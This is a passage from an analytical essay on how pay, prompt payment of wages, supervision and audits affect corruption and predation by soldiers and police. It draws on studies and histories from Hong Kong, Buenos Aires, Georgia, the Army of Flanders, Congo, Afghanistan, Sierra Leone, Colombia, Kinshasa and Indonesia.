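A department's average salary can also rise without anyone getting a raise. Hong Kong adjusts civil service pay in three broad bands that apply to all departments, so much of the difference between departments in a given year probably came from changes in who worked there. A department that replaced clerks with engineers would have a higher average salary, and perhaps fewer chances for small bribes. Bris and colleagues account for the size of each department and for lasting differences between departments, but not for changes in the mix of staff. Their result fits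 the theory well, but Ghana's sudden raise is better evidence about the effect of paying the same person more.

The police account for 58 percent of the complaints, 50 percent of the prosecutions and 45 percent of the convictions, but they affect the results much less than those figures suggest. Bris and colleagues excluded them from the first set of tests as an outlier, and in the main tests they are one department among 90. Among the police alone, higher pay again went with less corruption, but there were few observations and the result depended on what else the researchers controlled for. The study is therefore mostly about civil servants such as prison guards, housing staff and postal workers, and it counts bribes but not violence.

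The link between higher pay and lower corruption broke down around 1997, when Britain returned Hong Kong to China. Bris and colleagues repeated their analysis for every 15-year period in the data. In most of the clear results, higher pay went with less corruption, but in many of the periods between the early 1990s and the late 2000s it went with more. Enforcement had not weakened, and the number of ICAC investigators per 1,000 civil servants rose from about four in 1993 to six in 2002. But public confidence fell. The share of people who called the ICAC's work effective dropped by almost 20 percentage points between 1993 and 2000, and before the handover many expected corruption to get worse.

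Bris and colleagues conclude that the link between pay and corruption depends on how likely punishment seems. This makes sense, because an official deciding whether to take a bribe has to guess the chance of being punished. But the conclusion rests on a single episode, and the 15-year periods overlap by 14 years, so comparing them is close to repeating the same test. The survey respondents were also members of the public, not officials. Bris and colleagues considered whether pay freezes might explain the change, but thought it unlikely because the periods that begin in 2002 look normal again despite including several years of cuts and freezes.

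### Hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires

The formula implies that higher pay makes the most difference when the chance of detection is neither very low nor very high. *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) tested this in the public hospitals of Buenos Aires, where a campaign against corruption started in September 1996.

A hospital purchasing officer who takes kickbacks will tend to overpay, so a fall in the prices hospitals pay for basic, identical supplies suggests less corruption. Those prices fell by 15 percent in the first nine months of the crackdown. They rose somewhat after the checks eased, but stayed 10 percent below their old level.

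The officers' wages did not change during the study, so Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared officers who earned more than they could expect elsewhere with officers who did not. Wages made no difference to prices across the whole period, and no clear difference in the first phase of the crackdown, when the checks were strictest. In the second phase, an officer whose wage was 10 percent higher relative to other jobs paid about 2.5 percent less for supplies, compared with the time before the crackdown.

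The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. The estimates come from 544 purchases, and the wage effect has the same sign in the first phase as in the later one, so the difference between the two could be due to chance. Olken, who teaches the study to economics students, suggests that it probably doesn't settle the question.

It is also a study of procurement, not coercion. The supplier pays the kickback willingly, and the hospital loses the money. An auditor can find an inflated price by comparing invoices, so detection doesn't depend on someone being brave enough to report it. When a soldier takes a trader's phone, there is no invoice to check, so checks that worked quickly in a hospital might do very little on a road. The 15 percent figure almost certainly doesn't apply to soldiers, though the general lesson about wages and detection could.

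### Georgia replaces its police

The police improved most dramatically in Georgia after the 2003 revolution, when the new government used nearly every available means at once. Before then, police routinely tortured people and extorted money from drivers, business people and criminals, according to a 2003 account quoted in Osmanov's *Police Reform in Georgia*.

*Police reform in Georgia* (2010), a paper from the Norwegian anti-corruption center U4, reports that the government dismissed some 16,000 officers, with particularly deep cuts to the traffic police. In October 2004 it also raised salaries from an average of 80 to 90 lari a month to between 350 and 500, roughly four to six times as much. The Institute of Modern Russia quotes an Interior Ministry official, Shota Utiashvili, as saying that more than 200 officers went to prison in 2005 for taking bribes, and even more in 2006. By comparison,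 Hong Kong's records show about nine police convictions a year.

*Fighting Corruption in Public Services*, a World Bank book, explains that the reformers dismissed so many people at once because they thought new recruits to such a corrupt system would soon become corrupt too. This is the tipping-point problem described earlier. Some officials worried about road safety while there were no traffic police, but the reformers decided that the old force had only ever stopped drivers to collect bribes.

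Bribery seems to have fallen a great deal, although the surveys do not give comparable bribery rates from before and after the reform. U4's paper cites a survey from August 2003 in which 70 percent of respondents said most or almost all police officers were involved in corruption. A report on a 2006 survey, excerpted by the blogger borislvin, says that 80 percent of people in 2000 thought an officer they dealt with would ask for a bribe, and only 24.6 percent thought so in 2006. These figures measure expectations rather than actual payments. TC Team Consult's *Public Security in Georgia* (2006), based on a national survey of 1,400 people, warns that the 2000 survey covered only the capital, Tbilisi, and that little is known about its quality.

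Later surveys did cover bribes, but not those paid to the police alone. Modebadze, in *Georgia among developed countries in corruption tables*, reports that in 2010 only 3 percent of people told Transparency International they had paid a bribe to any of nine state institutions. In another survey that year, 0.4 percent said they had needed to pay a bribe for a service. According to the World Bank's book, only Finland had a less corrupt police force among the 86 countries in an international survey.

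One result in the 2006 survey is a reason for caution about all such figures. When TC Team Consult asked whether anyone had demanded money in exchange for protection, fewer than 1 percent said yes, even for the past five years. That period includes the years before the reform, when police extortion was supposedly routine. The question probably missed ordinary roadside bribes, which people may not have thought of as paying for protection.

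Even perfectly accurate data on bribery would not show how much of the improvement came from pay. The dismissals, the raise and the prosecutions all came within about two years, under a new government with strong public support. They also affected the entire country, leaving no comparison group like Ghana's customs officers. The raise may have reduced bribery a lot by giving officers something to lose, or not at all if they were mainly afraid of prison. It would help to know how bribery changed in branches of the ministry that got the higher pay but kept most of their staff.

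Higher pay may also have attracted different people. Olken describes two experiments on this. In India, students who appeared to cheat in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs, which suggests a corrupt service attracts dishonest recruits. In Mexico, researchers offered applicants for public jobs either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month, depending on where they lived. The higher wage attracted people who scored slightly better on a test of public service motivation, although they were less likely to have done charity work in the past year. If the same happened in Georgia, part of the effect of higher pay would have depended on first removing the old officers. A raise for serving officers, as in Ghana, could change the makeup of the force only slowly.

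Georgia's government paid for its police reform partly with foreign aid and partly by requisitioning money from business owners, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Police Reform in Georgia*. Money that police take on the government's orders isn't predation as defined here, but the business owners may not have noticed the difference. U4 found that the police had stopped harassing people for bribes, but that human rights abuses continued and outside control remained weak. Many Georgians still thought the police put protecting the government ahead of protecting civilians. The reform made the police more obedient to the government, so what civilians gained depended on what the government ordered.

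### Raising pay without raising the risk

Ghana is the only one of these four places that raised pay without having or introducing strict enforcement, and the only one where bribery showed no sign of falling. One case can't prove that raises always fail on their own, but the formula suggests that a small risk of dismissal would have been enough. In the earlier example, an officer could earn $100 a month elsewhere and $200 in bribes. If the government doubles a salary of $100 and the officer thinks only about the current month, the raise deters bribery when p is at least two thirds. If the officer expects to stay for 50 months, a p of just under 4 percent a month is enough. Most police officers probably expect to stay that long, so if Ghana's officers reasoned this way at all, they must have thought they were very unlikely to lose their jobs.

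Enforcement without a raise did better. Hospital prices in Buenos Aires fell by 15 percent although wages didn't change, and the largest drop came when wages seemed to have little effect. A ruler who can fund either higher pay or enforcement, but not both, should therefore probably choose enforcement, at least where soldiers and police already have enough to live on. Hong Kong's experience suggests that better pay can then reduce corruption further, but only while officials believe that the enforcement will last.

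These officials all had salaries to begin with, unlike unpaid soldiers such as South Sudan's. Giving a hungry soldier a first regular wage might reduce looting even if nobody is watching, but none of these studies tests that. The findings also apply only if the money reaches the people it is meant for, and announcing a pay rise, as Congo did for its army in 2025, does not guarantee that it will.

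## Getting pay and food to soldiers on time

A wage premium gives soldiers no reason to stay honest if they never receive it, and many soldiers get far less than their official salary or get it months late.

Late pay is a separate problem from low pay, and the Spanish Army of Flanders, which fought the Dutch revolt from the 1560s, had both. Parker (1972), in *El Ejercito de Flandes y el camino Español 1567-1659*, reports that a Spanish foot soldier's basic pay stayed at three escudos a month from 1534 to 1634, while food prices quadrupled. Bonuses, lodging money and a rise in the value of the escudo partly made up for this. According to Parker, the soldiers complained most that pay rarely came, and one commander wrote that some men did not know what pay was. When grain prices rose in 1649, England's Parliament gave its New Model Army extra pay until prices fell, whereas Spain could not pay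 even the wages it already owed.

### Where a month's wage goes

The pay chain is the series of people who pass wages from the treasury to the soldier. In Congo in 2005, it was the same as the chain of command. According to a cable from US Embassy Kinshasa (2005), each unit stated how much cash it would need the next month, the request went up through the commanders, and the cash came back down through them. A commander could profit by asking for too much or passing on too little.

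The usual way to claim too much pay is to put ghost soldiers on the payroll. These are names that don't belong to any serving soldier, and someone else pockets their pay. In the Congolese army, a company commander who declared 150 people used to receive pay for 150, according to the head of an EU mission to reform the army in Bruxelles2's *Army reform progresses in Congo* (2013). The army had been formed in 2003 from several warring parties, each of which gained by exaggerating its numbers. A South African assessment in 2004 estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the troops were fictitious, according to Wondo Omanyundu's *Who's Stealing the FARDC's money?* (2020) (the FARDC is the Congolese army). In the 16th century, captains in Flanders used the same trick, paying servants and peasants a little to stand in line at inspections.

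Commanders can also take a cut of real soldiers' pay, which is easier when pay is late. In Flanders each captain kept a company chest and lent soldiers money from it when the treasury sent nothing. When wages arrived, the captain received them first and deducted the loans, and nobody checked the sums closely. The government repeatedly tried to pay soldiers directly, but each attempt failed because the treasury soon ran out of cash and hungry soldiers went back to the captain for another loan.

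Cash can also be lost in transit. In February 2020, attackers ambushed an army jeep in eastern Congo that was carrying more than $100,000 in wages for one regiment, and killed all seven soldiers in it. Over the next three days, soldiers killed four civilians in revenge, according to researchers who track violence in the area, although an officer said the victims had died in crossfire. A few weeks earlier, soldiers of another regiment had accused their commander of stealing part of their rations. They fired into the air and refused to intervene in a kidnapping. The army said the commander had sold a shipment of frozen fish before it could rot and bought meat with the money.

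Even a soldier who gets the full wage may have no safe way to send it to a family far away. Many remote Congolese units have no bank nearby, so their soldiers have to carry the money or trust someone else with it.

Ghost soldiers cost the treasury money without reducing anyone's wage, while deductions come out of real soldiers' pay. Suppose a regiment has 1,000 names on its payroll at $100 a month, but 300 are ghosts and commanders keep $23 from each real soldier. The treasury spends $100,000 a month and $53,900 reaches the troops, but each soldier notices only the missing $23. If the treasury doubles salaries, the income from ghosts also doubles, from $30,000 to $60,000.

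### What a soldier with unpaid wages has to lose

Arrears, the wages that a ruler owes but has not paid, can deter theft for a while. A soldier who expects to collect them eventually, and would lose them if dismissed, has something to protect. Let w be the wage that actually arrives this month, A the arrears, and r the soldier's estimate of the chance of collecting them by staying honest. With v, b and p as before (the outside wage, the bribe and the detection probability), honesty and theft pay equally when

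w − v + rA = b(1 − p)/p

In the earlier example with a p of 0.5, a wage of $300 was just enough to deter a soldier who could earn $100 elsewhere and steal $200 a month. Suppose pay has stopped and the ruler owes him six months' wages, or $1,800. He will stay honest only if his chance of collecting the money is at least one in six. If the chance is one in ten, the arrears are worth only $180 to him, and he gains more by looting.

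Some people in the 16th and 17th centuries thought that owing soldiers a moderate amount was good for discipline. Ambrogio Spinola, who commanded the Army of Flanders, wrote that a small debt helped to keep them. The military writer Blaise de Vigenère thought troops who were sometimes short of money would be more obedient because they lived on hope. But r falls each time the ruler breaks a promise. The formula also assumes that a soldier can get by without stealing, which may not be true of someone with no wages or rations.

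A soldier in Flanders could not resign and collect his unpaid wages. Men enlisted until the army disbanded, which could take 30 years, and deserters lost their arrears. Enough loot could still make desertion worthwhile. After the sack of Mechelen in 1572, most of the field troops went home and regarded their loot as their pay.

### The mutinies that led to Antwerp

Soldiers could also collect their wages by mutinying, and those in the Army of Flanders did so more than 45 times between 1572 and 1607. Mutineers typically drove out their officers, elected a leader and held a walled town until the government paid them. Meanwhile they lived by preying on the surrounding country. In 1594 the mutineers at Zichem were demanding money from villages up to 50 miles away.

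The Spanish infantry received almost no pay between October 1570 and May 1572, and by December 1572 the government owed it 20 months' wages. The troops spent that winter besieging Haarlem. The city surrendered on terms in July 1573, so the troops could not sack it and got four months' pay instead. They mutinied for 18 days, until the government promised a pardon and paid each man 30 escudos, or ten months of basic pay. The Duke of Alba, who governed the Low Countries, and his son arrested the ringleaders despite the promised pardon, and broke a promise to pay the sick, the wounded and the heirs of the dead.

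The same troops mutinied again in April 1574, this time in Antwerp, and refused to trust anything without the king's signature. The company lists were seven years old, so officials could not work out what each of the 4,562 mutineers had earned or already received. They settled by paying half of what the mutineers claimed, and the mutiny cost about a million florins. Luis de Requesens, Alba's successor, complained that the mutineers had scared money away and ruined the government's credit, which must have made it harder to raise the next wages. Late that year, Spanish troops in Holland who had received nothing since June 1573 mutinied too.

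In July 1576 the town of Zierikzee surrendered, and the Spanish soldiers who had captured it mutinied and marched south to Aalst. Requesens had died in March, leaving a weak council in charge in Brussels. The council outlawed the mutineers, then extended the decree to all Spanish troops in the Low Countries. The States-General, an assembly of the provinces, began to raise an army against them.

Fagel (2020), in *The Origins of the Spanish Fury at Antwerp (1576)*, went back to the earliest accounts and found that what followed was an organized battle, although modern histories often describe it as a mutiny that turned into the plundering of Antwerp. Sancho Dávila, who commanded the citadel, let the mutineers in to join his other troops. On 4 November, about 4,800 soldiers attacked a city held by some 10,200. The mutineers fought under their own elected leader because they still had not received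 their wages. The attackers broke through after several hours, and both mutineers and loyal soldiers plundered the city.

The soldiers raped women, held foreign merchants for ransom and set houses on fire after emptying them. The new town hall also burned down. One Spanish official said the attackers had set it alight because defenders were shooting from it. The States-General counted 18,000 dead. Parker later estimated about 8,000, and historians now tend to put the number at around 2,500 civilians.

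Unpaid wages explain only part of this. Dávila said he had attacked first because the States-General's troops were about to attack the citadel, as they had done in Ghent. He also had a long feud with the city's governor. Gerónimo de Roda, the senior royal official in the citadel, told the king that he had forbidden the soldiers to sack the city or hurt women and children, and that they had all sworn to obey. Fagel thinks Roda knew they wouldn't. The soldiers had waited years for their wages and had little reason not to loot the richest city in the Low Countries.

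The government still owed the soldiers their back pay after they had looted. In April 1577 it paid 1,234,293 florins to 5,334 surviving Spanish soldiers, an average of 231 florins each, or more than three years of basic pay. They needed 489 donkeys and mules to carry their baggage and plunder over the Alps.

The later history of the Antwerp citadel is better evidence of the effect of regular pay. From July 1587 its 600 Spanish soldiers received 106 months' wages for 107 months of service, and Parker writes that no army behaved better. After May 1596 the money almost stopped. The garrison mutinied in August 1598, when the government owed it 159,285 florins, or about 265 per man. The citadel and its duties were the same in both periods, so the change in pay is a plausible cause of the mutiny. But many other units with large arrears stayed loyal, while some with hardly any rebelled. Mutineers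 also complained about exhaustion, winter campaigns and humiliating punishments.

### Bread instead of coins

The Army of Flanders eventually dealt with late pay by giving soldiers less money and more goods. From the 1590s most of them received government bread, usually a three-pound loaf every two days. The government deducted 15 florins a year for it, a sixth of basic pay, regardless of the market price. The government later supplied clothing, weapons and housing too. By about 1630 roughly half of a soldier's wage came in goods, and the rest went directly to him rather than through his captain.

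This worked better because merchants supplied bread on credit when the treasury had no coins. The government also found it easier to supervise a few large contractors than hundreds of captains. But contractors sometimes went bankrupt, and some sold bread containing broken biscuit, unmilled flour and lumps of plaster, which killed many who ate it.

Large mutinies stopped after 1607. Parker gives much of the credit to the regular supplies, but a long truce with the Dutch began at about the same time, harvests were good and enough money came from Spain. Desertion also became easier, so angry soldiers who might once have mutinied could leave. The supplies did not end predation, and according to Parker, soldiers in the 17th century still committed countless rapes, murders and robberies.

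### Taking the payroll away from Congolese commanders

The EU mission in Congo tried to stop soldiers' wages from passing through their commanders. It was to start in 2005 with eight advisers, according to IRIN's *EU to insert experts into national defence* (2005). One of the army's lowest-paid soldiers told Reuters, in a report published by the Mail & Guardian, that he made $29 a month and was still waiting for that month's pay. The general leading the mission said in the same report that his team had come to find a way to pay the soldiers but soon realized that the entire administration needed reform.

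Reformers of the Congolese army first had to find out who was in it. *Update on the status of army integration in the DRC* (Boshoff, 2005) described a census as the first of five steps in creating new brigades, because ghost soldiers, who existed only on paper, were already entrenched. With EU support, the government then carried out a biometric census, using physical features such as fingerprints, and separated the pay chain from the chain of command. In 2012 it began paying wages into soldiers' bank accounts. Opening the accounts required another count, which included wounded soldiers and families entitled to money for soldiers who had died.

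The counts removed many names. In 2011, when the army reorganized its brigades into regiments, the official strength in South Kivu province fell from 35,000 to less than 16,000. Apparently, more than half the names there did not belong to anyone on duty. Nationally, the budget listed about 205,000 base salaries for soldiers, police and security staff in 2020, down from 221,000 a year earlier. Wondo Omanyundu takes this as a sign that officials had cleaned up the lists, although the number of real personnel could also have fallen.

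Bank payments reduced embezzlement and made wages more punctual, but commanders could still forge a power of attorney and withdraw a dead soldier's wages. Widows regularly complained that this had happened. New or remote regiments could still receive their wages in cash, like the one whose jeep was ambushed. The army also kept paying bonuses in cash. The researcher Judith Verweijen counted seven types, including money for operations, food, health care and funerals, which together came to more than the soldiers' wages.

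These results cover names and money, not whether soldiers robbed fewer civilians. Verweijen doubted that higher wages would be enough to stop extortion. Commanders earned far more from roadblocks, mines and smuggling than from stolen wages, and had to pass some of that money to the senior officers who had appointed them. Soldiers who received their full wages might therefore still be ordered to collect money at roadblocks.

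### Paying Afghan police by phone

The Afghan police had a similar problem on a larger budget. The United States was spending more than $300 million a year on their salaries with little assurance that the money went to active officers, according to an official audit quoted in emptywheel's *SIGAR Finds Huge Problems with $300 Million Afghan National Police Payroll*. Almost twice as many police identity cards were in circulation as active police.

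In parts of Afghanistan without banks, officials called trusted agents delivered police wages in cash. They still paid 18 percent of the national police in 2014, according to Government Executive's *Program to Pay Afghan Police Through Mobile Money Transfers Could Curb Corruption* (2014). A US inspector general warned that this put up to $45 million at risk that year, about 9 percent of all police salaries. If the officers paid in cash earned the average wage, up to half their pay could have gone missing.

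The alternative was to send wages by mobile phone. A pilot began in 2009 with 53 officers, according to MIT Technology Review. Officers received a credit on their phones and exchanged it for cash at an approved agent, so the money no longer passed through their superiors. The scheme later grew to more than 500 police. Some employees thought they had received a raise of nearly 30 percent, when they were actually getting their full salary for the first time, according to *Mobile money*, an account of the program from the American aid agency USAID. If they were right about the increase, someone had been taking about 23 percent of their pay.

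A second pilot in 2015 covered the Afghan Local Police, a separate force, in Kapisa province. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, trusted agents were then paying 59 percent of that force. The new system let police send money to other users by text message, so they could support relatives elsewhere. Fingerprint records made it harder for someone else to collect their pay. According to the Better Than Cash Alliance, which promotes electronic payments, the police assumed that their first full wages included a bonus.

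Both pilots provide good evidence that deductions had been large, but the accounts come mostly from organizations that supported the program. They also measure only what police received, not how much they took from civilians. Doubling police salaries in Ghana did not reduce extortion of drivers, although an officer who suddenly gets even 30 percent more should have more to lose by it.

Removing ghost officers from the payroll can also leave real police unpaid. Donors stopped paying 30,000 Afghan officers they could not account for, according to WRAL's *30,000 Afghan Police Officers, on Front Line of War, Are Denied Pay*. The Interior Ministry's head of finance said these officers were fighting on the front lines. If half of them existed, the decision left 15,000 armed people without wages.

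### Congo doubles salaries

Congo doubled the pay of its soldiers and police in March 2025, while M23 rebels were advancing in the east. *Congo doubles salaries for beleaguered army amid rebel advance* (Corey-Boulet, 2025) reports that official salaries had averaged between $100 and $200 a month and that the budget counted roughly 260,000 soldiers and other security personnel. At those figures, the raise would cost between $312 million and $624 million a year. The government made the payments outside the budget, and a Congolese expert on public finance warned that nobody would be able to check the number of soldiers or their salaries. This is a particular risk in an army with so many ghost soldiers, who are on the payroll but do not serve.

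An officer in North Kivu said his troops had heard about the raise but had not received even their old salaries for two months. The banks had shut after the rebels captured the city of Goma. Payment through banks had kept wages away from commanders in peacetime, but it failed during a defeat, when soldiers had the most opportunity to loot. Troops looted Lubero, in the same province, in February, before the raise and while the banks were closed. They may well have been unpaid, but their looting is not evidence about the effect of higher salaries.

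Disputes over military pay continued in 2026. allAfrica's *Mutinerie des détenus militaires à la prison urbaine de Beni* (2026) reports that on 3 July, soldiers held in the prison at Beni climbed onto the roof to demand their wages, which they said the army owed them until a court convicted them. Africa Intelligence's *Questions raised over possible embezzlement of army reservists' bonuses* (2026) reports that by October the defense minister was asking for a freeze on the bank accounts used to pay the bonuses, because he disputed the list of recipients. These disputes involved prisoners and reservists, so they do not show whether ordinary soldiers eventually received the doubled salary, or whether those who did looted less.

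## Supervision by officers and outside monitors

Soldiers who get their full pay on time may still rob people if nobody is likely to catch them. A ruler uses supervision to raise p, the probability of detection, which reduces the wage premium needed to keep soldiers honest.

Watching soldiers more closely does not raise p by itself, because a theft is punished only if someone notices it, someone reports it to a person with authority, there is enough evidence, and the person in charge is willing to act. If each of these four steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, p is only about 0.41. If officers notice every theft but never report one, p is zero.

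The simplest way to detect theft is to keep an officer with the troops. The officer can also prevent theft, but can only watch one roadblock at a time. Auditors can monitor more troops by checking records against things they can count, such as a payroll against the soldiers on parade. Theft from civilians rarely leaves such a record, so a ruler also needs an office to hear victims' complaints. But in *Proud to Belong*, a study of traffic police in Ghana, Harris, Borcan and colleagues (2025) point out that police can imprison or injure people who complain about them.

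A ruler can also rotate units, which gives soldiers less time to make deals with smugglers or with the officers who should be watching them. But soldiers who will soon leave have less reason to care what happens to the people they rob. In *Handling and Manhandling Civilians in Civil War*, Humphreys and Weinstein (2006) argue that an armed group living off civilians can do better in the long run by leaving them enough to live on. Suppose a family produces $30 worth of food a month and needs $20 of it to survive. Soldiers can take $10 every month, or take all $30 once, after which the family flees. Taking $10 a month is more profitable if the soldiers stay for more than three months, so a unit that moves every month does better by taking everything.

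Even a unit that stays for years needs discipline. A soldier who takes the full $30 keeps all of it, but the whole unit shares the loss of the $10 a month that the family would have kept providing. In a unit of 100, the soldier's share of that loss is ten cents a month. Soldiers left to themselves will therefore steal more than is good for their own side.

### Discipline among fighters in Sierra Leone

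Humphreys and Weinstein tested this argument in Sierra Leone, where Human Rights Watch estimated that a civil war had killed more than 50,000 civilians. Between June and August 2003, a little over a year after the war ended, they surveyed 1,043 former fighters from all five factions. The two largest groups were the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), the main rebel force, and the Civil Defense Forces (CDF), a paramilitary force with a better reputation.

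The survey asked each former fighter how their unit had behaved during one randomly chosen period of the war. It did not ask about people's own crimes, because a war crimes court had just begun its work. Humphreys and Weinstein then grouped people who had served with the same faction in the same area at the same time, usually 5 to 15 per group, and averaged their answers.

They built an index of abuse, running from 0 to 1, from eight of the questions. These covered how the unit got its food, how likely it was to punish a fighter for robbing, raping or maiming a civilian, and whether it provided any education. The average score was 0.22. The RUF's district averages ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and the CDF's from 0.03 to 0.09. A separate measure of discipline used questions about offenses within the unit, such as stealing from a comrade or being drunk in combat.

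Humphreys and Weinstein found that weak discipline was the best predictor of abuse. When they compared units within the same faction and accounted for other differences, a unit whose discipline was one standard deviation weaker scored about 0.15 higher on the abuse index, which is more than half of the index's standard deviation.

Units were also more abusive if they had attracted more of their members with promises of money or diamonds, but this effect was much smaller. An increase of one standard deviation in such recruitment went with a rise of about 0.03 in the index. Humphreys and Weinstein write that the effect is about one standard deviation before controlling for other factors, but their tables imply a little over a third of one. The link also lost statistical significance in two of the four models that accounted for the unit's ethnic mix. The result does not mean that better pay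 makes soldiers more abusive, because these were promises made to attract recruits rather than regular wages that a fighter could lose by stealing.

The result for discipline has a more serious problem, because three of the eight questions in the abuse index ask whether the unit punished fighters who harmed civilians. A unit that punished every kind of offense would therefore get a low abuse score partly because of how Humphreys and Weinstein built the index. When they removed those three questions as a check, the estimated effect of discipline fell from 0.75 to 0.29 with one way of grouping the fighters, and from 0.70 to 0.22 with the other. The link remained statistically clear but shrank by about two thirds, although they describe their main findings as essentially unchanged.

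When Humphreys and Weinstein looked only at whether a unit took food from civilians by force, a measure more relevant to looting, they again found that undisciplined units did so more. Discipline therefore probably matters, though less than the headline estimate suggests. The same people described both the discipline and the abuse, so someone who wanted to make a unit look good could have overstated its discipline and understated its abuse. Looting may also have ruined discipline, or leaders who wanted plunder may have had no interest in imposing it.

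Serving near home did not replace discipline. CDF fighters often served in their home areas and treated civilians better, but within each faction, units fighting at home were not clearly less abusive than others once Humphreys and Weinstein accounted for other differences. Sharing an ethnic group with local civilians made no clear difference either.

### Long deployments and political training

Soldiers in a regular army also behave worse under weak command. In *Violence Against Civilians in the Second Intifada* (2013), Manekin studied a sample of Israeli combat soldiers who served during the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. Those who spent longer deployed among civilians were more likely to commit violence that their superiors had not planned or authorized. Manekin argues that long deployments wear down social and moral norms. The link between time deployed and violence was stronger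 in units with weak command structures, and Manekin concludes that good command and discipline can prevent much of the harm.

The idea that soldiers take less when they expect to stay applies to armed groups that live off civilians. The Israeli soldiers had a state to feed and pay them, so this finding need not contradict it. Shorter deployments probably help a ruler who supplies the troops properly, but moving troops often could make looting worse if they live off the land. Manekin's study covers unauthorized violence in general, so it is only indirect evidence about theft.

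Training might reduce the need for supervision if it changes what soldiers want. Oppenheim, Vargas and Weintraub (2013), in *Learning How (Not) to Fire a Gun*, tested this in Colombia's civil war. They used a survey of 1,485 former fighters to estimate how many members of each armed group had received military or political training in each part of the country. They compared these estimates with the number of civilians each group killed there each year from 1988 to 2005.

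In the FARC, a Marxist rebel army that taught its recruits to win the support of the population, political training was associated with fewer killings. The estimates predict 36 killings a year in an area where 20 percent of its fighters had political training and 29, or 19 percent fewer, where 80 percent had it. Military training alone was not associated with fewer killings, and in some versions of the analysis it was associated with more.

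The AUC, an alliance of right-wing paramilitary groups, showed a similar drop, from 41 killings to 33. Its political training rarely taught restraint and concentrated on wiping out support for the guerrillas, and Oppenheim and colleagues had expected it to increase the killing. They suggest that the AUC's teaching varied by region and over time, but the units that organized classes may also have been better run in other ways.

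This evidence has little bearing on predation, since commanders ordered many of the killings. The AUC's record on theft suggests that rules have little effect when commanders profit from breaking them. The group officially banned its troops from stealing, but breaches were common. It gave commanders a lot of independence and let them seize property for themselves.

### When supervisors share the money

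The calculations so far assume that a supervisor who catches a thief will report the theft, but the supervisor could instead ask for a share. In the earlier example, where p was 0.5, a monthly premium of $200 was just enough to deter an enforcer from taking a $200 bribe.

An enforcer who gets caught would pay a corrupt supervisor up to $400 to keep both the bribe and the month's premium. A supervisor who always demanded the full $400 would deter theft as well as an honest one, but would soon have no thieves to charge. Asking for $100 is more profitable. If the supervisor catches half of all thefts, the enforcer keeps $150 of each bribe on average and goes on stealing, while the supervisor collects the other $50. If the supervisor catches 80 percent, the enforcer keeps $120 and the supervisor collects $80, but civilians lose as much as before.

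Supervisors can also make predation worse by demanding it. Sanchez de la Sierra, Titeca and colleagues (2022), in *The Real State*, documented such a system in the traffic police of Kinshasa, the capital of Congo. After three years of building relationships with insiders, they worked with 160 people to record what happened at intersections and inside police stations in June and July 2015. The judicial police officers who negotiated with drivers wrote down the payments, as did officials from a separate agency that collected fines. Neither group knew the other was reporting.

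Officially, the police directed traffic and took drivers who broke the rules to a station to be charged and fined. In practice, bribes made up 78 percent of the revenue and fines the rest. The journal version (Sánchez de la Sierra, Titeca and colleagues, 2024) puts total revenue at five times the fines, which implies that bribes made up about 80 percent.

Police on the street collected 37 percent of the bribe money, mostly as small tolls. The other 63 percent came from a quota system in which station commanders told their teams each morning how many drivers to bring in. On average, a commander asked for about 19 drivers a day and got about 18. Around 11 of them paid a bribe that day and about two paid a fine. The average bribe was $20 and the average fine was $46, so even a guilty driver had reason to prefer the bribe.

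The commanders supervised this system well. They counted the drivers each team brought in, and the judicial police kept an accurate register of bribes for them. An officer who missed his quota might lose his police vest for several hours, which kept him from working, or be posted to what the police called a sterile intersection, where few cars passed. The commanders had a kind of quota too, since they paid officials above them to keep their positions. A commander's official wage was $103 a month and an ordinary officer's was $69, while unofficial income averaged at least $2,572 for each member of the station's staff, more than any realistic pay rise could match.

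Drivers could lower their bribes by calling a powerful friend. About 23 percent of those taken to a station had one, and their bribes were 38 percent lower. Taxi drivers were only a third as likely as other drivers to have such a friend, and they paid the most.

To measure the harm the quotas did, the researchers encouraged commanders on randomly chosen days to ask a team for no more than half its usual number of drivers. Comparing those days with normal ones separates the effect of the commanders' demands from that of the bribes police would have taken anyway.

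Lower quotas reduced total bribes. Street police did not make up the difference by taking more for themselves, and fines did not change. Much of the extortion therefore happened because commanders had ordered it. Based on the experiment, Sanchez de la Sierra and colleagues estimate that the quotas caused 65 percent of traffic jams at the intersections and nearly all the accidents. Police would climb into cars to grab the keys, or leave the intersection to accompany a driver to the station, sometimes at rush hour.

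The quotas also seem to have led to false accusations. Higher quotas increased unverifiable accusations, such as dangerous driving, six times as much as they increased verifiable ones, such as driving without a license. Unverifiable accusations can be true, but the observers at the intersections also described more accusations as false when quotas were higher.

The experiment lasted about a month, covered part of one city, and tested quotas only for a day at a time. If commanders lowered quotas permanently, police might look for other ways to make money. Still, the results are strong evidence that adding supervisors can increase predation. In *Kinshasa's Traffic Cops Run an Extortion Scheme*, Sanchez de la Sierra recommends that reformers focus on the managers and limit officers' power to charge drivers or take them to a station.

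Another recommendation is to give station officials a large share of the fines for real offenses. This would give them a reason to collect fines instead of bribes, but it would also reward false charges, the danger that Polinsky and Shavell found in paying enforcers for each offender they report. The reform would probably work only after false charges became harder to bring.

### Auditors from outside

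A ruler who can't trust commanders can send auditors who don't depend on them. Olken (2007) tested this in *Monitoring Corruption*, using road projects in 608 Indonesian villages. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national program, and a local team bought the materials and hired the workers. Government auditors normally checked about 4 percent of projects. In randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction that their project would certainly be audited.

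Olken needed a measure of theft that did not depend on the auditors, so he sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. Other researchers checked local prices and asked villagers what the workers had earned. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had actually cost, and counted the difference between that and what the village reported spending as missing money.

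About 28 percent of spending was missing in the villages without a guaranteed audit. Audits reduced this by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the method, and Olken settles on about 8. The reduction was the same whether auditors came both during and after construction or only afterward, so the threat of an audit probably mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

Almost 20 percent of the money was still missing in villages that were certain of an audit, because the audits rarely led to the prosecution of village officials. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, and not proof of theft. The usual penalty was embarrassment when the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. The audits worked best where voters could soon punish the village head for what the auditors found. In villages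 where the head faced an election within two years, the missing share fell to about 6 percent.

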